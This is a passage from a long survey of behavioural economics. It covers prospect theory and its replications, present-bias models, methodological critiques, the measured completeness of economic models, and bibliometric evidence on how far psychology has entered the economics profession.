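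The result is also awkward for Ruggeri's replication. In the 1979 problem the smaller prize was three-quarters of the larger, which would be $22.50 here. With chances of 25 and 20 per cent, Farres's participants needed only $18.19 on average, so most of them would presumably have taken the 25 per cent chance of $22.50. In the 1979 study, 65 per cent of the Israelis chose the 20 per cent chance of the larger prize. The two studies used different sums and methods. McGranaghan and colleagues had argued in 2024 that random errors distort such pairs of choices. When both chances are small, the options differ less in value, so people make more mistakes and majorities move towards 50 per cent. Such errors can easily weaken a majority, but it is harder to see how they would produce a clear majority for the other option.

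Parts of prospect theory had failed similar tests before. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility works well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40 per cent of people. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested the 1992 revision of the theory, in which the weight on a prize depends on how it ranks among the others. Changing a prize's rank moved its relative weight by at most 3 per cent. Without that revision, the theory still has its original flaw of sometimes predicting that people will prefer a plainly worse lottery.

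The patterns found in the 1979 experiments have therefore held up better than the formula. People do treat certainty as special, and the way options are described does change what people choose. But the laboratory estimates that economists used in models of insurance and share prices describe a narrow set of gambles.

### Back to Simon?

Oprea cites Simon's 1955 article for the idea that people use a simpler procedure when the best one takes too much effort. Oprea defines complexity as the effort needed to carry out the procedure that solves a problem, which also recalls Simon's example of a travelling salesman with too many routes to compare. Imas told Graci that the view of anomalies as responses to complexity goes back to Simon, and that economists still don't know what makes a choice difficult.

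A computer scientist's measure of difficulty doesn't capture how hard a problem is for people, because people get some problems wrong that are very easy by that measure. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Many people confidently answer 10 cents, even when the stakes are high.

The return to Simon is only partial. Imas wants to describe people as maximising within limits on their attention and memory. This is close to what Stigler did with the cost of search, and is open to the same objection from Simon. Thaler and Imas mention satisficing as an alternative, but say economists have no good models of it and so cannot tell how its predictions would differ from those of maximising. Thaler is less enthusiastic than Imas about the cognitive work. Imas concedes the main worry about it, that limits on attention and memory give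 a theorist many more numbers to adjust until the model fits.

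## Do behavioural models replace rational choice or amend it?

The worry about extra numbers applies to most of behavioural theory, because its usual method is to take a formula from the rational-actor model and add a number to it. The best-known addition concerns delay. In 1997 David Laibson rewrote the formula for choice over time as

U = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …]

As before, δ shrinks a benefit a little more with each period of delay. The new number, β, shrinks every delayed benefit by the same proportion, however long the delay. Economists call a β below 1 present bias. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used the same formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and Laibson applied it to one person at different dates.

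Someone with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 who values every euro equally prefers 100 euros today to 110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's 110 is worth 0.7 × 110 = 77 to her now. If she can have 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31, the 0.7 applies to both, so they are worth 70 and 77 and she plans to wait for the 110. On day 30 she can have the 100 immediately, so the 0.7 no longer applies to it and she takes it. With β = 1 the formula reduces to the standard one, and she waits both times.

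The standard formula can explain why she takes the 100 today only if she is absurdly impatient. Her δ would have to be below 100/110 a day, which makes a euro due in 30 days worth less than six cents today, and nobody that impatient would pay into a pension.

Ted O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in 1999 that it matters a great deal whether people know about their own bias. Suppose that a worker finds filling in a pension form as unpleasant as losing 50 euros, that each day's delay costs her another 5 euros later, and that she gives future costs only 0.7 of their weight. Doing it tomorrow then seems to cost 0.7 × (50 + 5) = 38.50, so she puts it off, and tomorrow she faces the same sums. If she always believes that she will do it the next day, she never does it. If she foresees her own procrastination, she compares doing it today with the delay she would really face. She would accept four days,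 since 0.7 × 70 = 49, but not five, since 0.7 × 75 = 52.50, so she fills in the form at most four days late.

### Rabin's case for nested models

Laibson's model is nested, because it contains the rational-actor model as the special case β = 1. Erik Eyster and Rabin built a nested model of the winner's curse in 2005. In their model, a number between 0 and 1 measures how far bidders overlook the information that a rival's low bid gives about the value of an oil field, and 0 gives the standard theory of auctions.

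In 2013 Rabin argued that behavioural economists should build models this way whenever they can, as "portable extensions of existing models". Economists can then estimate β from data on saving instead of arguing about whether people are rational, and an estimate of 1 would favour the rational-actor model. They can also keep using their existing mathematics. A portable model takes the same inputs in every setting, so a theorist cannot invent a new bias for each anomaly. This partly meets Friedman's demand that a rival model cover as many cases as the original.

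Models are harder to make portable than Rabin's recipe suggests. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found in 2015 that people showed very little present bias when they chose between payments at different dates, but considerably more when they chose when to do tedious work. One likely reason is that people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. An economist therefore has to decide which choices β, the present-bias parameter, applies to before using it in a new setting.

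A behavioural model that nests the standard one always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well, because its extra parameter can be set to the standard value. A better fit to those data is therefore no evidence that β belongs in the formula. To show that it does, an economist has to predict choices that she did not use to estimate it.

### The case for leaving the model alone

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the Princeton theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer rejected the whole exercise. They argued that economic theories are about choices, not the brain, so evidence about feelings or mental processes can neither support nor refute them. Pareto and Samuelson had earlier taken the same position.

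They had already shown in 2001 how an economist might handle temptation on those terms. Suppose a woman decides in the afternoon between a restaurant that serves only salad and one that serves salad and burgers. In the rational-actor model, an extra dish cannot make her worse off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she may order salad at either restaurant, but resisting the burger takes effort. If the salad is worth 10 to her and the effort takes away 3, the second restaurant is worth only 7. Her choice of the first restaurant reveals that effort, so an economist doesn't have to ask how tempted she feels. Like Laibson's saver, she will pay to remove an option, but unlike him she never goes back on a plan.

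In a 2006 review, Pesendorfer objected to the new models themselves, and Schettkat's *Revision or Revolution* (2018) quotes his main complaints. An experimenter can fix a person's reference point, but an economist studying wages or house prices cannot observe it, so "the theory allows too many degrees of freedom". A second objection applies to the woman with the pension form. She compares 50 with 38.50 and picks the smaller cost, but the 38.50 depends on a forecast of her own behaviour that has been wrong every day for months. Pesendorfer saw no obvious reason why someone so mistaken should maximise that formula rather than do something else.

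Schettkat replies that nobody observes optimisation either. Economists assume that people optimise and then treat whatever they chose as the optimum. In 1988 Becker and Kevin Murphy explained drug addiction as the rational choice of people who care little about the future, but this leaves it unclear why so many addicts seek treatment. A theorist can adjust an unobserved discount rate to fit behaviour as easily as an unobserved reference point.

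Gul and Pesendorfer's rule also excludes less evidence than it seems to. Most of the evidence that won acceptance for behavioural economics consists of choices, such as mug owners' refusal to sell, which the rule allows. The objection about the woman with the form is harder to answer, and it is a reason to prefer models that also describe how people reach their mistaken forecasts.

In *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?* (2012), the game theorist David Levine argued that the rational-actor model already predicts most ordinary behaviour well, both in the laboratory and outside it. In a voting experiment he ran with Thomas Palfrey, for example, turnout fell as the electorate grew and rose when the contest was closer, as the model predicts for voters who weigh the cost of voting against their chance of deciding the result.

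Erik Angner summarises the case that behavioural economics is doomed, in which its findings fall into three groups. Some, such as concern for other people, fit a standard utility function with one more term. Others do not replicate. The rest are real, but economists can add them to the standard model as needed, so nothing remains for a separate field to do. The second group is smaller than sceptics expected, since the classic anomalies have mostly replicated. By including the third group, sceptics concede that some behavioural findings belong in economics, and Angner concludes from this that the field is not doomed.

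### One more tool

In a 2015 lecture to the American Economic Association, the applied economist Raj Chetty proposed that economists start from a policy question and add psychology when it improves the answer, instead of arguing about whether the rational-actor model is true. His examples were decisions about how much to save, how much to work and where to live. Psychology might give a government new ways to influence these decisions, better predictions of what a policy will do, and a better estimate of whether people will gain from it.

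Chetty compared this with a choice that economists routinely make without dividing into rival schools. Many models assume that the pleasure of a holiday this year does not depend on whether one went away last year. The assumption is false but often harmless, and economists drop it when it causes trouble.

Rabin had taken a similar view, writing in 2002 that "most mainstream economic assumptions are great" and that the new work continued the research programme that economists learn in graduate school. Thaler predicted in 2016 that the label "behavioural economics" would disappear and that economics would become "as behavioral as the topic requires".

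Angner, a philosopher and economist at Stockholm University, agrees that the contrast has faded but thinks the behavioural side won. When Angner's publisher asked referees about a new edition of a textbook on behavioural economics, several said the book exaggerated how much the field differs from standard economics, and Angner could not tell whether they were behavioural or standard economists. He made this argument first in Behavioral Scientist and then at greater length in an academic journal.

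Angner describes post-war neoclassical economics as deliberately rejecting anything inside a person's head. On that description, an economist who adds framing or inertia to a model is no longer doing neoclassical economics. Behavioural economists, by contrast, are free to use the rational-actor model, and they do so as a benchmark, as the hypothesis that an experiment tries to reject, and usually as the standard of a good decision. An economist who draws freely on both approaches, as Chetty does, is therefore doing behavioural economics.

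The claim that behavioural models replace rational choice depends on a strict definition of neoclassical economics, which is closer to Gul and Pesendorfer's view than to Becker's. Becker assumed stable preferences over things like prestige and envy, which are hard to observe. If the essence of the approach is maximising in markets, as Becker thought, then Laibson's saver violates only the assumption of stable preferences, and modelling her is a much smaller departure. Levine and Angner describe the same absorption of psychology into economics and mostly disagree about what to call it.

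### Optimisation in disguise

Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer agreed in 2010 that behavioural and rational-choice economics had become hard to tell apart, and saw this as the problem. Behavioural economists had promised more realistic psychology, but Berg and Gigerenzer thought the field had only made the as-if argument more elaborate. A shopper in the rational-actor model compares two sums of weighted utilities. In prospect theory she must also set a reference point, put each probability through a formula with an exponent of 0.61 and maximise the result, a procedure nobody believes people follow.

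Like Simon before him, the Berlin psychologist Gigerenzer wants models of the steps people actually take. In an example that Schettkat repeats, a baseball player catches a ball without calculating where it will land, by watching it and adjusting his running to keep the angle of his gaze constant. Friedman would say he runs as if he had solved the equations. But a player who had solved them would run straight to the spot and wait, while one who follows the gaze rule will often still be running when he makes the catch.

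Gigerenzer, Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig proposed such a rule for gambles in 2006. The chooser first compares the worst outcomes and, if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, takes the gamble with the better one. Otherwise, the chooser compares the chances of the worst outcomes and, if these differ by at least ten percentage points, takes the gamble with the smaller chance. If that doesn't settle it, the chooser takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

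The rule handles the Israeli choices without any multiplication. Between a certain 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, the worst outcomes are 3,000 and nothing, so it picks the certain 3,000. Between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, the worst outcome is nothing in both cases, and its chances of 75 and 80 per cent are too close to decide the choice, so the rule picks the larger prize of 4,000. It also gives the popular answers to Allais's problem with the original payoffs in millions, which the 1992 version of prospect theory fails to do.

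The priority heuristic fails badly elsewhere. Someone who followed it would choose 11 euros for certain over a 99 per cent chance of 100, because 11 is more than a tenth of 100. Its inventors accepted that it works only when the gambles have fairly similar average payoffs. An economist who uses it therefore needs another rule for recognising such cases, which prospect theory does not require.

Berg and Gigerenzer also objected to how behavioural economists decide that a choice is a mistake. Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler kept the axioms and Bayes's rule as the definition of good reasoning. Berg and Gigerenzer ask instead whether people who break the axioms end up poorer, sicker or less happy, and say that economists have seldom checked. Some apparent failures also disappear when researchers reword the question. Doctors are several times more likely to solve a problem like the one about the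 auditors' warnings when it gives counts of patients instead of percentages.

This criticism is strongest against axioms that people can violate without harm. It is weaker when most people choose a pair of gambles that is worse than the alternative whatever happens, or when the woman with the pension form loses money every day by her own reckoning. The charge about realism remains, and recent work on complexity, which starts from how hard people find a problem, partly answers it.

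### Calls for a new paradigm

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (2011), in *Behavioral Economics: Toward a New Paradigm*, went further than Berg and Gigerenzer and catalogued the ways in which economists had avoided facing the behavioural findings. They dismissed the findings as minor. They redescribed odd behaviour as rational, for instance by assuming that a man who carries an umbrella every day has worked out that checking the forecast is more trouble than carrying it. They loosened the model slightly, for instance by allowing imperfect knowledge. They also left difficult questions to other disciplines, as Samuelson did when he left the origin of preferences to psychologists and sociologists.

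Etzioni thought none of this worked. The man with the umbrella can decide whether to check the forecast only if he knows what it is worth before he has seen it, which is a form of Simon's objection to Stigler. Etzioni also argued that economists cannot take preferences as fixed and study prices separately, because each affects the other. When people start to worry about the environment, they drive less, which changes the prices of cars and fuel, and those prices change what people want.

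Etzioni conceded that no alternative paradigm existed, but thought behavioural economics could be the basis for one if it included emotions, social norms and culture. He also wanted economists to treat rationality as a matter of degree. In a study of American telephone customers, 65 per cent would have saved money by paying for each call instead of a flat rate, while 35 per cent had chosen correctly. Researchers could measure how far each group was from the best choice and what moved them closer. This is a sensible programme, but it relies on the rational-actor model to define the best choice.

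In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, the legal scholar Antara Haldar argued that economists had admitted exceptions at the edge of their paradigm to protect its centre, and that behavioural economists had gone along with this by confining themselves to nudges. Snower (2020), in *Economist Dennis Snower Says Economics Nears a New Paradigm*, argues that neither camp offers a way out of the old paradigm, since both explain the economy by the decisions of separate individuals. Snower compares their repairs with the extra circles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's system to keep the earth at its centre.

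The comparison with Ptolemy is partly fair, since a theorist can always add another parameter. But Copernicus had a system to replace Ptolemy's, whereas Etzioni, Haldar and Snower have no formula that predicts what a saver or a bidder will do. Friedman's challenge therefore still applies to them, as it did to Simon.

### How much does each model predict?

Several of these disputes depend on how large the departures from the rational-actor model are. Some economists regard them as real but small enough to leave out of most calculations, like air resistance on a falling ball. Economists can measure the size of these departures for choices made in experiments.

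Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, start from the fact that no model can predict everyone's answers exactly. If 179 people value the same gamble differently, even the best single prediction will miss most of them. They therefore compare a model with two limits, a naive guess and the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information:

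completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − smallest possible error)

A model that does no better than the naive guess scores 0 per cent, and one that captures everything predictable scores 100.

An earlier version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), applies the measure to data in which 179 students in Zurich valued 50 gambles, half over gains and half over losses. The naive guess was the gamble's average payoff. The best possible prediction was the average answer that other people gave to the same gamble. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated each model on nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. The average squared error was 103.81 for the naive guess, 99.67 for expected utility, 67.38 for prospect theory and 65.58 for the best possible prediction. Expected utility therefore scored

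(103.81 − 99.67) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 11 per cent

and prospect theory scored 95 per cent. Hardly anything was left for a better theory of these gambles to find, unless it used information about the people. The best model of how people make up sequences of coin tosses, by contrast, was only 24 per cent complete.

The gap between 11 and 95 is weaker evidence against a low-order correction than it first appears, because the naive guess was already quite sophisticated. It was the average payoff, and working that out is most of what the rational-actor model asks of someone facing small gambles. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, used the 25 gambles over gains from the same data and started from a cruder guess, the midpoint between the two prizes. For a 95 per cent chance of 20 francs and otherwise nothing, the midpoint is 10, the average payoff is 19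 and the students' average answer was 15.16. Measured from the midpoint, the average payoff counts as a theory and captures about half of what is predictable.

| Model | Completeness, starting from the average payoff | Completeness, starting from the midpoint | Starting from the midpoint, with parameters based on earlier studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average payoff | 0 per cent | 49 per cent | 49 per cent (no parameters) |
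| Expected utility | 11 per cent | 62 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Prospect theory | 95 per cent | 97 per cent | 64 per cent |

For the last column, Einsiedler removed the advantage of fitting the models to the data by drawing parameter values at random from the range that earlier studies suggest and averaging the prediction errors. Prospect theory's lead over expected utility fell from 35 percentage points to 12.

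This supports part of Pesendorfer's complaint, and Fudenberg, Gao and Liang add to it in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form*. They generated random answers, requiring only that each value lie between the two prizes and that a plainly better gamble get a higher value. Prospect theory fitted these invented data well too, with an error about 28 per cent as large as the error from using the average payoff. Its 95 per cent score on the real answers is therefore less impressive than it looks, since it could have fitted most sensible answers.

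The parameter that bends prospect theory's weighting function greatly improved the predictions and added only modest flexibility, while another, which raises or lowers the whole curve, added much flexibility and little accuracy. Setting both to 1 gives expected utility. Einsiedler also averaged the predictions over the whole permitted range of parameters, without estimating any, and found that prospect theory was 81 per cent complete and expected utility 30 per cent. Fitting cannot explain that gap, so it must come partly from the form of the theory.

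For simple gambles, then, the departure from expected utility is too large to count as a small correction. That result does not necessarily extend to other choices. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, concluded that prospect theory would have to explain their experimental data much better before economists took it seriously. Prospect theory also becomes more restrictive, and so has more chances to be wrong, as gambles get more complicated. On invented data, its error is 57 per cent of the error from predicting with the average payoff when gambles have three prizes, and 83 per cent when they have six. Bernheim and Sprenger found it wrong for gambles with three prizes. Completeness also does not measure what happens in markets, where a rational minority may correct a large mistake or a near-rational mistake may have large effects.

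### Kuhn's test and Lakatos's

Thaler's anomalies and Etzioni's call for a new paradigm both borrow from Kuhn's account of science, which Kuhn doubted fitted the social sciences at all. For a paradigm shift, Kuhn required anomalies, a crisis and a rival paradigm incommensurable with the old one, meaning that scientists cannot fully translate one into the other's terms or judge them by a shared standard.

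A nested model looks like the opposite of this. Laibson's formula and the standard one use the same symbols, and economists can choose between them by estimating β. Heise's *New Economics, paradigm shifts and the lack of philosophical foundations in economics* accordingly classes behavioural economics as a swing within the dominant paradigm. Heise sees a precedent in Keynes, whose theory of slumps economists soon absorbed into the old framework as a special case for the short run. Keynes had expected committed opponents to waver between thinking him wrong and thinking he had said nothing new. The argument that behavioural economics is doomed rests on similar objections.

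Kuhn would not have accepted the point about symbols so quickly. Newton's equations follow from Einstein's at low speeds, but Kuhn still held that the theories were incommensurable because "mass" means something different in each. The meaning of "preference" has shifted in a similar way. In the rational-actor model, a person prefers what she chooses, and satisfying her preferences makes her better off. The woman who never fills in the form chooses delay every day and is worse off by her own account. Economists who agree on β can therefore disagree about what is good for her, and no estimate will settle that disagreement. The two theories share a standard for judging predictions but only part of one for judging welfare. Simon's satisficing also changed what counts as a rational choice and was a better candidate for a Kuhnian revolution, but it did not replace any existing theory.

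The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a test that suits gradual change better. A research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members will not give up, and a protective belt of others that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only account for past failures. A rival programme deserves to replace it if the rival predicts more.

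Whether behavioural economists changed the hard core depends on what was in it. Becker listed maximising, market equilibrium and stable preferences, and behavioural economists mostly kept the first two. If the core includes the claim that people forecast correctly and choose consistently, they gave up much of it. Economists never agreed on a list, so we cannot use Lakatos's scheme to settle how deep the change went.

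His question about new facts has clearer answers. Laibson's model predicts that people who know their own bias will pay to restrict their later choices, which a rational actor facing no temptation would never do. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines, in a study published in 2006. They offered customers a savings account that paid no extra interest and locked their money away until a date or target the customers had chosen, and 28 per cent opened one. De Bondt and Thaler also predicted their result on losing shares before they found it. Prospect theory has done worse recently. It predicts a jump when a certain prize becomes merely likely, but the jump did not appear in the answers that Farres and colleagues collected.

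## How much of the economics profession has changed?

Journals make it easier to find out how many economists took up behavioural ideas than whether they gave up the hard core of their theory. Historians have searched hundreds of thousands of articles for the vocabulary of behavioural economics and traced which works economists cite.

### Counting words

Geiger searched the full text of journals in JSTOR, a digital archive, for articles published between 1950 and 2010. Few contained the phrase "behavioural economics" before the mid-1990s, but by 2010 almost 2 per cent of economics journal articles did. The phrase was more common in five leading journals, where about 4 per cent of articles contained it in the 2000s. Even there, economists used it far less often than ordinary terms such as "monetary policy".

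The leading journals were ahead of the rest in publishing behavioural economics in nearly every year. The field therefore did not spread from minor journals, which fits the decision of Wanner's circle to submit its papers directly to the leading ones.

"Bounded rationality" spread earlier, growing in use from the mid-1970s and peaking in the leading journals in the 1990s. Economists adopted Simon's name for the problem but mostly ignored his solution, "satisficing". That term was most common in the late 1970s and 1980s, around the time of his Nobel prize, and then fell back to roughly its 1950s level.

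Only 17 of the nearly 4,000 articles in the *Journal of Political Economy*, which the University of Chicago publishes, contained "bounded rationality". That is about 0.4 per cent, compared with roughly 1.3 per cent in the other four journals. Geiger takes this as a sign that the Chicago tradition was still strong, and Galofré-Vilà points out in *Network analysis of "top-five" economics journals* that the journal's past editors came largely from Chicago. But authors may also have expected a cold reception and sent their work elsewhere. The journal did publish the coffee-mug experiments and Lamont and Thaler's article on Palm, so its editors were not closed to the evidence.

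Counting words can overstate or understate the influence of behavioural economics. Geiger's search covered reference lists, so it included articles that only cited a work with "behavioural economics" in its title. An attack on the field, such as Gul and Pesendorfer's, would count as much as a contribution to it. The search would also miss an article that estimates present bias among pension savers without naming the field anywhere. Even the 1979 article on prospect theory lacks the phrase "bounded rationality". One of Geiger's five journals, the *Journal of Economic Literature*, specialises in surveys, which probably name fields more often than other articles do.

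The term "behavioural economics" also has more than one meaning. *Maps of Behavioral Economics* looks for the field's roots without choosing its leading figures in advance, and finds that behaviourist psychologists played an overlooked part. Some of them use the term for the study of how hard an animal or a smoker will work for a drug as its price rises. The ambiguity is a smaller problem in economics journals, but a search across all the sciences would mix two largely unrelated literatures.

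### Economists who write about rationality

Delcey, Goutsmedt and Truc (2025), in *One Sentence at a Time*, tried to search by meaning instead of by word. They collected 289,538 English-language articles published in 329 economics journals between 1900 and 2009. A language model converted each of the articles' 61 million sentences into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar numbers. A search for rationality could then find a sentence about firms maximising profit even if that sentence didn't contain the word.

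The model was trained mostly on recent texts, so it might not have captured what economists meant by "rational" a century ago. To allow for this, Delcey and colleagues made a separate standard for each year. For 1910, for example, they averaged all the sentences from 1905 to 1915 that contained "rational" or "rationality", then looked for sentences from 1910 that were close to that average.

They then took the tenth of articles closest to these yearly standards and grouped those that cited the same works. A group on behavioural decision theory made up around 2 per cent of these articles from 1979 to 1986. By the 2000s, three behavioural groups made up about 30 per cent, similar to the share rational expectations held in the 1980s, at the height of its influence.

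Thirty per cent of a tenth is 3 per cent of all articles, which is close to Geiger's figures of almost 2 per cent for economics journals generally and 4 per cent for the leading ones. Behavioural economists had therefore become the largest group discussing rationality, but most economists were not taking part in that discussion. The estimate is rough because Delcey and colleagues could not find citation data for about a quarter of the articles published after 1945, and their data stop in 2009. They also had to leave out formulas, so they would miss a model that appears only in an article's algebra.

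Citation counts show that economists took up Kahneman and Tversky's work more widely than Simon's. By 1980, economists were citing the 1979 article on prospect theory more often each year than Simon's 1955 article. By the late 2010s, more than 1 per cent of all economics articles cited the prospect theory article, whereas neither Simon's article nor Allais's ever passed 0.2 per cent. Prospect theory was already gaining readers rapidly before Wanner's programme began in 1984, which bears on Heukelom's argument that the programme did much to make the field.

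Economists nevertheless cite Simon more now than they did in his lifetime. Delcey and colleagues consider three explanations. Behavioural economists may have returned to his ideas, his defenders may be citing him to criticise behavioural economists, or economists may be citing him as an ancestor without taking up his approach. Delcey and colleagues tentatively prefer the last, because no lasting group of economists formed around Simon's work. Citation data alone cannot settle the question, which would require reading the articles to see how they use his work.

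The same caution applies to Nobel prizes. Citations of Kahneman's work with Tversky rose clearly after his prize in 2002. Akerlof's Nobel lecture was titled "Behavioral Macroeconomics and Macroeconomic Behavior", yet Geiger found that none of the five leading journals had cited it by 2013. Economists evidently honoured Akerlof mainly for his earlier article on the market for used cars, which those journals had often cited and which explains how buyers' ignorance of quality can ruin a market of rational people.

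### One programme becomes several

Researchers can also use reference lists to map the field. One such map uses 5,423 articles from 1945 to 2018. These are articles with a behavioural subject code and others with close citation ties to the 446 works that the coded articles cite most. The map links two works when the same article cites both, so works on the same subject end up close together. An article on insurance may cite both Allais and prospect theory, for example, while an article on fairness cites neither.

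In the 1970s, 86 per cent of the works on this map came from psychology journals. By the 1980s, psychology's share had fallen to 29 per cent and economics journals supplied 42 per cent. Prospect theory was the central work on the map in the 1990s, when articles cited it 2.7 times as often as the next most cited work, up from 1.6 times in the 1980s.

Behavioural economics divided into specialties from the 2000s, when economists who studied fairness, choice over time or financial markets mostly cited work in their own area. Behavioural finance had been the most self-contained part of the field since the 1980s. Fairness and cooperation became the largest specialty in the 2010s, and Kahneman and Tversky's articles of the 1970s lost their central place.

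The lasting specialties each formed around a few formal models. Papers on anomalies drew most of the citations at first, but within about a decade those on models such as Laibson's formula for present bias had overtaken them, much as Wanner's circle had expected. Regret theory, in which people choose partly to avoid wishing they had chosen otherwise, also had a formal model and its own group of articles in the 1990s, but that group later disappeared.

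Authorship also became less exclusively American. Americans working without European co-authors wrote about 75 per cent of the articles in the 1980s and early 1990s, 60 per cent in the mid-2000s and only 30 per cent by the end of the 2010s. European experimenters had prepared for this by inviting the leading Americans to some seven summer schools in Amsterdam over about a decade. Zurich, Amsterdam, Rotterdam, Cologne and Bonn became centres of the field.

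This map has its own bias, because it leaves out most books and favours articles that cite the established classics. For instance, a group of legal scholars working on behavioural questions appears in one corner of the map in the 2000s but is gone in the 2010s. They may have stopped doing the work or stopped citing economists.

### How much psychology came in

Braesemann (2019), in *How Behavioural Economics Relates to Psychology*, tested whether economists had absorbed psychology by examining whether they cited it. The study used 122 articles published between 1974 and 2013 in ten prestigious general economics journals, each of which cited at least two of ten founding works of behavioural economics. Braesemann compared these with random samples of ordinary economics and psychology articles, and with 130 psychology articles that cited the same founding works.

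In the 1980s, behavioural economics articles cited about one work in psychology for every five in economics. After 2010 they cited about one for every 20. Ordinary economics articles averaged about one for every 33, so the difference had become small. The behavioural articles also used mathematics and data about as often as other economics articles. Six articles, about 1 per cent of those in the citation network, received more than 40 per cent of the citations between the disciplines. Kahneman, Tversky, Loewenstein and Slovic wrote most of the six.

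Braesemann concludes that a few established researchers imported selected findings, which economists then debated among themselves. The falling ratio probably overstates the retreat, however, because psychologists' findings have moved into economics journals. Kahneman and colleagues published the mug experiments in an economics journal, so an economist who cites them today adds to the count for economics, even though loss aversion, the idea behind them, came from two psychologists.

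Truc adds that the number of behavioural articles matters as well as what each one cites. If economists publish 10 behavioural articles in one year, each with eight references to psychology, and 200 in a later year, each with two, the typical article has become less psychological, but the total number of references to psychology has risen from 80 to 400. Broadly, Truc found that links with psychology weakened within behavioural economics after the 1980s but grew stronger across economics. Behavioural economists also drew more on management studies and the natural sciences from the 2000s, and they still cite psychology more than the average economist does.

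Economists rarely cite psychology. Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, measured citations between economics and 16 other disciplines from 1970 to 2015, giving more weight to the journals that each discipline's leading journals cite most. Economists' citations of psychology had grown since 1990 but still made up only a little over 1 per cent of all their citations. They cited political science about twice as often.

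The share of psychologists' citations that went to economics more than doubled after the early 2000s, to a little over 1 per cent. Angrist and colleagues presume that behavioural economics was responsible. If so, it carried ideas from economics into psychology as well as from psychology into economics.

Historians disagree about whether this makes economics an open discipline. Angrist and colleagues found that since about 1990 economists have cited other social sciences more than psychologists have. Truc, Santerre and colleagues, in *The interdisciplinarity of economics*, compared economics with all the social sciences and humanities and ranked it, with management, as the least outward-looking. They also found that the most influential economics journals had contributed little to the recent opening. Behavioural economics has done best in those journals, but its success there doesn't necessarily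 show that the profession has become more open, because an economist can publish a behavioural article and cite mainly other economists.

Some leading behavioural economists responded by moving away from economics. Truc argues that this freed them from some of the discipline's ideas about how people ought to choose and let them take a more radical approach, but loosened their ties to its main concerns. Other economists may therefore be least likely to read the most ambitious departures from the rational-actor model.

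### Codes, posts and textbooks

Geiger could not use economists' subject codes to count behavioural articles, though they should give a better count than keywords, because the behavioural codes came too late. The earliest article with the general behavioural code dates from 2007, the earliest with a code for behavioural finance from 2009 and the earliest with one for behavioural macroeconomics from 2013. Nobody relabelled older work, so John Conlisk's 1996 survey "Why Bounded Rationality?" carries codes for methodology and general microeconomics, and Akerlof's lecture on behavioural macroeconomics carries only ordinary macroeconomic ones.

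The codes are better evidence of official recognition than of growth. Delcey and colleagues note that behavioural economics got a code only after more than two decades, whereas neuroeconomics, the study of economic decisions through brain activity, got one at about the time its first articles appeared. But neuroeconomics remained mostly outside economics journals. Only 5.5 per cent of its works on the citation map for the 2010s came from journals of economics or management.

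The behavioural economists Thaler and Shiller were presidents of the American Economic Association in 2015 and 2016 respectively. The National Bureau of Economic Research gave behavioural finance a working group, but it has no full research programme for behavioural economics. Its behavioural economists work within programmes on subjects such as labour, public economics and asset pricing. This could mean either that the field lacks standing or that economists in every field can use it.

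Job titles are an equally poor guide. Charles Plott used to advise young experimenters not to present themselves as experimental economists, because departments hired only traditional ones. Someone who followed similar advice might have been hired in labour economics or finance and then done behavioural work, and a count of behavioural appointments would miss her.

The economists who do the hiring and editing are a small group. By Galofré-Vilà's count, more than 40 per cent of articles in the top five journals between 2000 and 2024 had at least one author from one of nine American universities. Past editors of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* came largely from Harvard, where Laibson and Mullainathan taught. A movement that won over a few of these departments could quickly become prominent without persuading most economists elsewhere, so prominence in those journals is an unreliable guide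 to what an ordinary department teaches.

Opinion polls suggest that the basic claim of behavioural economics is no longer controversial among economists. When the University of Chicago's business school asked its panel of prominent economists whether insights from psychology predict important market outcomes that fully rational models do not, most agreed. But an economist can accept that statement without ever using a behavioural model.

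Teaching has changed less than opinion. Gregory Mankiw's *Principles of Economics*, one of the most widely used introductory textbooks, covers behavioural economics in part of a late chapter on the frontiers of microeconomics. *Economics* (2015), an introductory textbook by Laibson, List and Daron Acemoglu, also starts from the principle that people try to choose the best feasible option. Many doctoral students learned the theory of choice from *Microeconomic Theory* (1995) by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, which begins by defining rational preferences. Doctoral students can now usually take behavioural economics as an option, but they learn the rational-actor model first and the anomalies as departures from it.

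Teaching the rational-actor model first is practical, because students need to know it to understand the models that include it as a special case. It also means that economists still share the rational-actor model, even when many of them doubt that it describes people well.

### The larger shift towards data

Over the same decades economists changed their methods more than their view of human nature. In 1990 about a third of the citations in top economics journals went to empirical articles, which analyse data rather than develop theory. Angrist and colleagues used machine learning to sort articles into the two kinds and found that this share had since risen by about 20 percentage points. Empirical articles also began to attract more citations than theoretical ones in the same journal.

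Galofré-Vilà extended the record to 2024 by studying all 7,628 articles that the top five journals had published since 2000. Geiger's five journals were the same, except that they included a journal of surveys instead of the *Review of Economic Studies*. The share of microeconomic theory fell, while work on economic development and economic history grew. Development articles averaged 205 citations and microeconomics articles averaged 114, the lowest of the ten categories.

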